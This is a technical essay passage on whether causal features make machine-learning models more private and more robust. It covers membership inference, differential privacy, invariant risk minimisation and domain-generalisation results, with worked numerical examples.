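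On a dataset called Child, where the label is the result of an X-ray report, the source of the non-members made a large difference:

- With non-members from the same source, the attack was over 60% accurate against the network on small datasets and slightly better than guessing against the causal model. Once the dataset had more than 10,000 examples, it was no better than guessing against either.
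- With non-members from the altered source, its accuracy against the network rose with the size of the dataset, to as much as 80% at 50,000 examples. Against the causal model it was below 60%, and it fell to 50% for datasets of more than 100,000.

Tople and colleagues also used coloured images of handwritten digits. The digits 0 to 4 had one label and 5 to 9 had the other. In the training data, the first group was mostly red and the second mostly green. The colour was wrong for 10% of the images in one part of the training data and 20% in the other, but for 90% of the test images. They trained their causal model with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which looks for features on which the same classifier works best in both parts of the training data.

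| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 70% | 69% | 53% |
| Ordinary training | 87% | 16% | 66% |

### Membership or a change of source?

An attack can separate these members from non-members without detecting any effect of membership. An attacker could guess "member" whenever the model labels an example correctly. Against the ordinary digit model, this attacker would be right about 86% of the time, because the model labels 87% of members correctly and 84% of non-members incorrectly. But the attack would work almost as well if the members were replaced with new images in the training colours, which the model had never seen, because it detects which source an image came from.

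The three invented bird models show the same problem. Model A uses only the background, Model B also memorises the 50 exceptions, and Model C uses the bird's shape. The table gives the accuracy of this simple attack when half of the photographs were in the training data.

| Model | Memorised photographs | Non-members from the same source | Non-members with random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 50% | 72.5% |
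| B | 50 | 52.5% | 75% |
| C | None | 50% | 50% |

With random backgrounds, A looks almost as leaky as B even though it has memorised nothing. Only C looks safe, because its accuracy doesn't depend on the background.

*Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes this as confounding, which also makes it hard to judge a drug when the treated patients were healthier to begin with. The paper defines memorisation as the causal effect of including an example in the training set. Y(1) is the score an attack gives an example if the model trained on it, and Y(0) is the score if it didn't. The effect is the average of Y(1) − Y(0), whereas the usual measure is the average score of members minus that of non-members. For Model A and random backgrounds, the usual measure is 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, while the causal effect is about 0.

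Even and colleagues use a definition close to the memorisation score, with an attack's output in place of a correct label. Retraining a model many times, with and without randomly chosen examples, directly measures the effect of including them. For a finished model whose known members and non-members differ, they propose estimators that correct for the difference. They mainly apply these to language models, where the members are often documents from before a cut-off date and the non-members are newer. We know of no test of causal models that uses such a correction.

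The results on the Child dataset fit this explanation. Each example normally matters less as a dataset grows, so memorisation should become harder to detect. It did with non-members from the same source, but with the altered source, the attack on the network became more accurate. Tople and colleagues prove that attacks on a causal model become useless as the training set grows without limit, and note that this need not hold for associational models. But their proof depends on comparing training sets from different sources, and an associational model can still reveal which kind of source it learned from even when no single record matters.

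They defend the set-up as realistic because a hospital may share its model with hospitals elsewhere. That is a good reason to test predictions under distribution shift. But a privacy test in this set-up needs a comparison with an attacker who sees the patients' records but not the model. If the two hospitals' patients differ enough, that attacker could also tell many members from non-members, without any information from the model.

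### Would any small set of inputs do as well?

The results with non-members from the same source are the better evidence about memorisation, and there the causal model did leak less on small datasets. But it was also much simpler than the neural network, which had three hidden layers of 128, 512 and 128 units, with over 130,000 weights between them. The whole causal graph for the Child dataset has 230 parameters.

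Suppose we predict a label from a table with one row for each combination of input values. Every input has three possible values, and there are 36,000 training examples.

| Inputs | Combinations | Average examples per combination |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 81 | 444 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.6 |

With two inputs, removing one example from an average row changes the estimated probabilities by at most about 1/4,000. With ten inputs, many examples are alone in their row, and the table stores their labels. Both results hold whether the inputs are causes, effects or coincidences. An equally small non-causal model should therefore leak about as little as a causal one on data from the same source.

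A model that uses spurious features might leak less than a causal model, because causes can be rare. If only one patient in a dataset has a mutation that causes a disease, a causal model can learn the mutation's effect only from that patient's record. A model that instead used a much more common correlate of the disease, such as coffee drinking, would depend less on any one person.

In their experiment on Sachs, another of the tabular datasets, Tople and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of the number of inputs. They added non-causal inputs to a causal model that used two parents as inputs.

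| Model | Attack accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 causal inputs | 50% | 79% |
| With 1 non-causal input added | 52% | 75% |
| With 2 non-causal inputs added | 61% | 68.8% |
| Neural network, all inputs | 76% | 73% |

The attack improved as the model moved away from the true causes, but the number of inputs also increased. The non-members also seem to have come from the altered source, where non-causal inputs make them easy to tell apart from members. Testing a model with two non-causal inputs on members and non-members from the same source would separate the effect of using causal inputs from the effect of the number of inputs.

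### Better generalisation without better privacy

The 2020 theory assumes that the causal features are known, which they rarely are for images. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models*, tested whether training methods designed for distribution shift still improve privacy. They trained networks on images of digits and clothing rotated by 15° to 75°, then tested them on images rotated by 0° and 90°. Their "stable" features are what we call core features, such as the shape of a digit.

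Networks that were more accurate on the new angles usually leaked less, but Random-Match was an exception. It trains a network to represent randomly paired images of the same class similarly, and it was more accurate on the new angles than IRM but leaked more. Leakage was more closely related to how well a network had learned stable features than to its accuracy on the new angles. The researchers measured stable features by checking whether the network represented rotated copies of the same image similarly. Perfect-Match, which trains on known pairs of such copies, scored best on accuracy, leakage and stable features. It is an ideal case, since real datasets seldom include such pairs.

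Mahajan and colleagues explain why a more accurate model does not necessarily leak less about its training data. In a two-class problem, a classifier is right whenever it gives the correct label more than half of the probability, but an attacker can use the exact confidence. Suppose two models are 99% confident in the right label for all their training examples. On new examples, the first is 99% confident in the right label for four out of five and wrong about the rest, while the second is always right but only 70% confident. The second model generalises better, but an attacker can recognise all of its training examples by the higher confidence. Against the first model, the attacker is right only 60% of the time when half of the examples come from the training set.

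In a simpler simulation, one feature had a spurious link to the label and the other had a stable link. When the test data differed only slightly from the training data, a model that could see only the stable feature was less accurate than an ordinary model but leaked less. Mahajan and colleagues conclude that stable features protect privacy. But the members in their attack came from the training sources and the non-members from the test sources, so the attack has the same problem as before. By definition, a model that uses stable features behaves similarly on both kinds of source. They also propose using the attack to measure how stable a model's features are, and their experiments support that use better than the privacy claim.

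The results on chest X-rays were inconclusive because the study had no reliable way to measure stable features. With one hospital dataset held out for testing, two methods leaked about the same amount of information, even though one had a larger generalisation gap.

They also trained ordinary and Perfect-Match networks with DP-SGD at privacy budgets from ε = 1 to 10. Perfect-Match was more accurate on the new angles at the same ε. On the digits, Perfect-Match without privacy noise leaked about as much as it did at ε = 5 or 10, while ordinary training without noise leaked far more than at any of these budgets. The accuracy result doesn't depend on the attack, so it is good evidence that knowing which images share a stable feature helps a private model. However, the ordinary network didn't have this information. Pairing the images also means that an original image can appear in several rotated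 copies, in which case its protection is weaker than ε suggests.

Another experiment tested leakage about a finished model's input, rather than its training data, by checking whether an attacker could tell from the output if the input digit was coloured. The attack was 98% accurate against ordinary training and 70% against Perfect-Match, although both models were about 95% accurate on the new angles. The researchers had coloured each digit with 70% probability, so always guessing "coloured" would be right about 70% of the time. The output of the Perfect-Match model therefore seems to have given the attacker no information about colour.

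Tople and colleagues had claimed more generally that nobody can infer non-causal features from a causal model. This claim is too strong when features are correlated. In the lung disease example, a high predicted risk suggests that a patient smokes, and therefore probably drinks more coffee.

Zhang and colleagues found that training against spurious features did not lower leakage, which is consistent with these results. They compared training photographs with others from the same source, so better behaviour under distribution shift could not make the training photographs harder to identify. Their robust networks also received whole photographs, including the details that make it possible to memorise exceptions, whereas the causal models for tabular data were given only the causal features.

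### Causal graphs for synthetic data

An organisation may want to publish artificial records that resemble its real ones. In *Causally Constrained Data Synthesis for Private Data Release* (2021), Chandrasekaran, Edge and colleagues gave the network that generates such records a causal graph. If a treatment affects a test result, for example, the network generates the treatment first and then uses it to generate the result, whereas an ordinary network generates all the attributes together.

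Their theorem gives the causal generator a smaller ε, using an argument similar to the one from 2020. The theorem again limits the worst case to records that the true causal process could produce, and for finite datasets it needs further assumptions about the non-causal model. In the experiments, both kinds of generator had the same ε, as we would expect from DP-SGD. It ranged from 2.36 for 1,000 simulated pain patients to 12.42 for 2,950 students' answers.

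Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that, without privacy noise, causal generators improved the usefulness of the data for later tasks by 2.42 percentage points on average, while non-causal ones reduced it by 3.49. They also report that private generators with a full or partial causal graph resisted membership inference better than non-causal generators with the same ε.

These generators keep every attribute, so the improvement can't come from dropping inputs. But a causal graph also rules out many connections between attributes, which leaves the network less freedom to memorise. Giving another generator a wrong graph with the same number of arrows would show whether the improvement depends on the arrows being causal.

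### Hiding the source of the data

Causal features have a clearer advantage against attackers who want to learn facts about a whole dataset, such as which region a company's customers live in. *Distribution inference risks* (Hartmann, Meynent et al., 2022) identifies three reasons why a model can reveal such facts.

One cause of leakage is that the relation between inputs and label differs between the possible sources of the training data. If a sales model predicts more surfboard purchases in July, the customers probably live in the northern hemisphere. A more accurate model makes this easier to infer, so accuracy and secrecy conflict. Using only causal features can resolve the conflict, because their relation to the label should be the same in every realistic source. Hartmann and colleagues also note that using fewer features of any kind removes some of these differences.

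Using only causal features doesn't remove the other two reasons, a model of the wrong form and limited data. Suppose that y is x + 1 plus random noise, where x is the only cause of y, and someone fits a straight line that has to pass through zero. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the slope approaches 2.5 as the data grows. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it approaches 1.75. An attacker who sees the slope can tell which range the data came from, even though the model uses only the cause. With a line of the right form, the average slope is the same for both ranges. The fitted slope still varies twice as much between small samples from the narrower range, which gives the attacker a weaker clue that fades with more data.

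Hartmann and colleagues also consider an attacker who wants to know whether a party, such as a hospital, contributed data. The attacker knows what that party's data generally look like but not the exact records. In their experiments, IRM could leak less than ordinary training, even when the attacker saw the model's parameters. Differential privacy for single records offers little protection here, because a private model can still learn to use a hospital's metal token from its many scans, and using the token would reveal that those scans were in the training set. A model that uses only the signs of pneumonia would not reveal the hospital's participation in this way.

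## Why generalising without memorising is not learning causal structure

Tople and colleagues argued that causal features make a model more private, but a private model has not necessarily learned causal features. At small ε, a private model can't rely on the details of single examples, and it does about as well on new data from the same source as on its training data. The patterns it relies on still may not be causes of the label, because a non-causal pattern can also hold in tens of thousands of examples and in every new batch from that source.

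### A private learner that chooses colour

Suppose we have 60,000 images of handwritten digits, each coloured red or green and labelled 0 or 1. The label is usually 1 for digits from 5 to 9, and for red images of any digit. Shape predicts the label correctly for 45,000 images, and colour for 54,000. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made similar data by labelling each digit according to its shape, flipping a quarter of the labels at random and then picking a colour that usually matched the final label. Shape is therefore a cause of the label, and colour is an effect of it.

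A very simple private learner could choose between the two features like this:

1. Count the images that each feature labels correctly.
2. Add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/ε to each count.
3. Use the feature with the larger noisy count for all predictions.

Adding or removing one image changes each count by at most 1, so the two counts together change by at most 2. Noise of scale 2/ε therefore gives differential privacy with budget ε and δ = 0. At ε = 1 the noise has scale 2 and the gap between the counts is 9,000, so the probability that the learner picks shape is less than 1 in 10^1,950.

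| | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 90% | 75% |
| New images, same source | 90% | 75% |
| New images where colour matches the label 10% of the time | 10% | 75% |

The learner memorises almost nothing, since the finished model records only which feature the learner chose, and no single image noticeably affects that choice. It also generalises perfectly in-distribution, but it fails badly when the link between colour and label reverses.

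More data from the same source would make the choice of colour even more certain. With 6 million images, the gap would be about 900,000. A stricter privacy budget doesn't help much. The probability of choosing shape is about 2% at ε = 0.001 and 39% at ε = 0.0001. The probability approaches 50% as ε falls but never exceeds it, because the noise affects both counts equally.

A more sophisticated learner would make the same choice. If the errors of the two features are independent, shape and colour disagree on 18,000 of the images, and colour is right on 13,500 of those. Following colour on every image is therefore the most accurate rule for this source, and any learner that aims for accuracy here will approach that rule as the data grows.

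### Different causes, same data

Different causal graphs can produce exactly the same distribution of data. For example, two processes could generate the colours and labels of a set of images in which each label is equally common. In one, the label comes first and someone picks a matching colour 90% of the time. In the other, the colour comes first and someone assigns a matching label 90% of the time. Both processes produce 45% red images with label 1, 45% green images with label 0, and 5% of each mismatched kind. A hidden common cause of colour and label could produce the same figures.

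The two worlds produce different data only if somebody intervenes. If we paint every image red, half of the labels are still 1 in the first world, but 90% are 1 in the second.

No method that sees only samples from the shared distribution can tell these worlds apart. Suppose that in 70% of its training runs, a learner concludes that the label causes the colour. Its training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so it reaches this conclusion equally often in both. In the second world, it is therefore wrong 70% of the time. Whatever the percentage, the learner is wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. This holds for any amount of data and any privacy budget.

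Experts can disagree about the direction of a causal arrow. Schölkopf and colleagues treat handwritten digits as effects of the label, while a fictional student in the dialogue that ends Arjovsky and colleagues' paper treats most image labels as effects of the image. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) use a mathematical model that generates the features from the label, but note that one could equally well treat the features as causes.

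Extra information can settle the question. We could repaint some images before the annotators see them and check whether the labels change. We might also already know something about the causal graph, for instance that the labels existed before the colours. Data from several sources can help too, if the sources differ in the right way.

Privacy-preserving training may also act as regularisation, which restricts how closely a model can fit its data, but this would not necessarily help the model learn causal structure. In the digit example, restricting both features equally would leave colour ahead. *Causal Regularization* (2019) recommends more regularisation for a causal model than prediction alone requires, but it relies on assumptions it calls oversimplified and does not claim to solve the hard problems of causal inference.

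### In what sense differential privacy is causal

*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) describes the privacy guarantee in causal terms, where the cause is an example's presence in the data, or its value, and the effect is the algorithm's output. This description does not imply that private models learn causes.

In their example, a mother and son, Ada and Byron, both take part in a survey about a genetic disease. With ε = 0.5, changing only Ada's record changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most 1.65. But if Ada's actual genes were different, Byron's might be too. Both records could then change, and the limit would rise to 2.72.

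Because the two records are related, the published result can also reveal more about Ada than the limit for one record suggests. Tschantz and colleagues use this to explain a long-running disagreement about whether differential privacy assumes that people's records are independent. Differential privacy needs an assumption of that kind to limit the statistical association between one person's record and the output, but not to limit the effect of changing one record.

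In the digits example, differential privacy therefore limits how much any one image's record can affect whether the model relies on colour or shape. The process that produced the images set the causal relationship between colour and label before training began.

### What a second source adds

Suppose the 60,000 images come from two sources of equal size, and colour matches the label in 80% of the first and 90% of the second. Arjovsky and colleagues used these rates in their training data.

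| Correct labels | First source | Second source | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 22,500 | 22,500 | 0 |
| Colour | 24,000 | 27,000 | 3,000 |

A private learner could add noise of scale 2/ε to all four counts and choose the feature with the smaller difference between sources. Each image affects only two of the counts, so the privacy budget is still ε. In real samples, the differences would vary by about 100 by chance, far less than 3,000. At ε = 1, the learner would almost surely choose shape and score 75% where the colour link reverses.

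This learner is as private as the previous one and memorises as little. It does better because it is given the source of each image and relies on the assumption that whatever is the same in both sources will stay the same in the next. If colour had matched 90% of the labels in both sources, the counts would have provided no basis for rejecting it.

Researchers often discard this information by shuffling their data. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the creators of the MNIST digit dataset shuffled the images so that the training and test sets contained similar mixes of writers. If we shuffled the two sources above, colour would match about 85% of the labels in each half and look as stable as shape. Splitting the shuffled data at random cannot restore the difference between the sources, because both parts follow the same distribution.

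### Invariant causal prediction

In 2016, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen turned this idea into a method called invariant causal prediction. It assumes that the sources, or environments, differ because of interventions on some variables, but that the direct causes produce the label in the same way in every environment. The method fits a separate regression in each environment for different subsets of the inputs, to find a subset whose prediction errors have the same distribution everywhere.

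Arjovsky and colleagues use three variables to illustrate the search for an invariant regression. X₁ is random, Y is X₁ plus noise, and X₂ is Y plus noise, so X₁ causes Y, which causes X₂. X₁ and the noise in Y each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X₂ has a variance of 1 in both. The table shows the best regression for predicting Y and, by our calculation, its average squared error.

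| Inputs | Coefficients, variance 10 | Coefficients, variance 20 | Error, variance 10 | Error, variance 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 |
| X₂ | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.09 and 0.91 | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Only the regression on the cause, X₁, has the same coefficient in both environments, but its error is more than ten times as large as the others'. Its advantage appears only when an intervention changes X₂. If X₂ is set to a million, for example, the regressions that use X₂ predict absurd values, while the regression on X₁ is unaffected.

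Invariant causal prediction would reject X₁ here, because the size of the errors changes with the noise in Y. But the method is impractical with many inputs, since the number of subsets to test doubles with each one, from 1,024 for ten inputs to over a billion for thirty. The inputs also have to be meaningful variables with causal relations between them, which individual pixels are not.

### Invariant risk minimisation

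Arjovsky and colleagues designed IRM, which Tople and colleagues later used as their causal method for images, to avoid these limits. The network learns its own invariant features instead of selecting inputs. The practical version minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the network's output, Rₑ(Φ) is its average loss in environment e, and λ sets the importance of invariance. The slope measures whether multiplying the output by a number w slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in that environment.

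In the digit example, a network that uses colour might make every prediction with 85% confidence. That is too high for the first source, where colour predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, and too low for the second, where it does so 90% of the time. The slopes are therefore not zero, and the network is penalised. A network that uses shape can make its predictions with 75% confidence in both sources and avoid the penalty.

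Arjovsky and colleagues got results close to those of Tople and colleagues when colour matched only 10% of the test labels, but they also trained a network on grey images.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Memorisation has little to do with the failure, as the ordinary network's training accuracy of 87.4% shows. The best possible rule without memorising is to follow colour, which is right for 85% of the training images. The network probably gained the other 2.4 points by memorising some labels. Private training could remove those points without reducing the network's reliance on colour.

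### Features that only look invariant

IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across the training environments, but Rosenfeld and colleagues show that features without a stable relation can also pass this test. In their model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, and d "environmental" features have a relation that varies between environments. In the linear case, IRM reliably finds the fixed features only when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, its best solution also uses environmental features and has a lower training error than a classifier that uses only the fixed ones.

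Suppose two environmental features, brightness and background colour, are measured as numbers and are equally noisy. For images with label 1, their averages are 3 and 1 in the first environment, and 1 and 3 in the second. For label 0, the signs are reversed. Neither feature is stable, but for label 1 their sum averages 4 in both environments. A classifier that uses the sum therefore looks invariant, but it would be wrong about most images in a new environment where both averages for label 1 are −2.

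A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would expose the problem, because the sum there is only 2. In general, each additional environment can rule out one such combination. Photographs probably have far more environmental features than any dataset has environments. The coloured digits have two training environments and only one environmental feature, which may be why IRM does so well on them.

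The result is worse for non-linear networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that uses only the fixed features on inputs close to the training data, but uses all features elsewhere. With 1,000 environmental features, the network might use them on only about 3 in 100 trillion training inputs, so no realistic dataset would reveal the problem. In an environment where the correlations reverse, the network can get almost everything wrong. The theorem doesn't show that training would find such a network. But because the network nearly minimises IRM's objective, a good score on that objective is weak evidence that a network will cope with a new environment.

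*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tests digits whose colour, rather than shape, has the stable link to the label. The failures of IRM's practical version were more evident on these digits, so its success on the original ones may depend partly on which feature was stable.

Even a method that found every stable feature would not necessarily identify which ones are causes. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting skin cancer from two groups of causes and two groups of symptoms. If the new patients have different skin tones, one group of symptoms relates to the disease differently, but the other may relate to it as before. If so, a model that uses the causes and this second group of symptoms is as stable as one that uses only the causes, and it can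 be more accurate.

### Do causal features work better in new places?

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested causal features on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset had records from several domains, such as racial groups in a diabetes task. They trained models on some domains and tested them on others.

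They used existing research to sort the features. For diabetes, they classed education, sex and past smoking as causes. An "arguably causal" set added features such as obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but can also change because of it. They classed high blood pressure and heart disease as effects.

Models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in both the training domains and the new ones on all 16 tasks. Adding effects of the label to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had such effects. IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features in any of the eight tasks that allowed the comparison. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks.

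These comparisons partly measure the value of having more information. The hospital mortality task had only five causal features out of 7,491. In 7 of the 16 tasks, the models with only causal features did little more than predict the most common label. But Nastl and Hardt also measured how much accuracy fell between the old and new domains, which is where causal features should have an advantage. In seven tasks, the fall was significantly smaller with all features. Causal features did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, and only because the model using them predicted the most common label.

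Nastl and Hardt argue that real datasets rarely meet the theory's assumptions, though they do not dispute the theory itself. It assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes and that the causal relation is the same everywhere. But causal relations in society often vary. For instance, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did much less in California.

They also suggest that their result arises because the best classifier for one domain is the best for all if the domains contain the same cases in different proportions. This is true if the label depends on the features in the same way in every domain, but not in general. The coloured digits are a counterexample. Their training and test data contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, but following colour is the best rule on the training data and the worst on the test data.

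*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) examines three of the tasks with the largest gaps and replies that the features labelled causal were often the least stable. In the income task, place of birth and race were labelled causal, but their relation to income changed a great deal between domains, while many non-causal features hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude either that the labels were wrong or that unmeasured factors affected both the features and the outcome. Both explanations are plausible, and both suggest that stable causes are hard to identify even in well-studied data.

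They also simulated data in which the outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features, and s = 1 in training. If s stayed at 1 in the test data, a model with all features did better. If s changed to −1, the model with only x did better. However, the equation uses r to generate y, so we could just as well call r a cause whose effect changes. The simulation is really a comparison of stable and unstable features.

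The equation also gives the size of shift needed before dropping the unstable features reduces error. If x and r are independent, using r adds an error proportional to (1 − s)², while ignoring it adds an error proportional to s². Ignoring r is therefore better only when s is below 0.5, meaning the link has lost more than half its strength. In the digit example, colour is less accurate than shape only when it matches fewer than 75% of the labels. The domains in the 16 tasks may not have differed enough for causal features to help.

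Kostin and colleagues calculate when causal knowledge helps if a few labelled examples from the new domain are available. They study linear regression with plenty of data from the old domain and a list of feature sets that might be invariant. In favourable cases, the number of new examples needed to get within a small distance h of the lowest possible error falls from the order of d/h to d, where d is the number of features. With 50 features and h = 0.01, that is 50 examples instead of 5,000, ignoring constants.

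The benefit depends on how much the candidates' errors differ in the new domain. If the difference is smaller than about log(number of candidates)/(number of new examples), no algorithm can reliably choose the best one. For two candidates and 100 examples, this threshold is about 0.007, again ignoring constants. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, so causal knowledge is most useful when the new domain differs greatly from the old one.

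### When a model has to learn causes

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process behind its data. This is compatible with the results of Nastl and Hardt, because the theorem concerns an agent that adapts its decisions to each shift, whereas Nastl and Hardt tested fixed models on a few shifts.

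A simplified example with the digits shows why adapting requires causal knowledge. An agent can take 70p or bet on an image, winning £1 if the label is 1. It knows that someone will paint every image red. If the label causes the colour, painting does not affect the label and the bet is worth 50p on average, so the agent should take the 70p. If the colour causes the label, the bet is worth 90p on average, so the agent should take the bet. An agent that chooses well in many such situations must distinguish the two graphs.

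A model that ignores colour doesn't adapt in this way. Where colour matches only 10% of the labels, the shape rule still scores 75%, but an agent that knew about the reversal could score 90% by inverting the colour rule. Relying only on invariant features protects against unknown changes, but it is usually less accurate than adapting to a known change.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a similar claim about agents that can achieve many goals. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up that extends the 2024 result to mediated tasks, in which an agent's decisions also affect the outcome indirectly, by changing other parts of its environment.

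The 2024 theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but not how it could learn it. Samples of colours and labels from a single source would not be enough, because they fit both graphs. The agent would also need some repainted images, or to know whether the colour or the label came first. Private training could use repainted images too, because with enough of them, many examples would share the pattern that changing the colour does not change the label.
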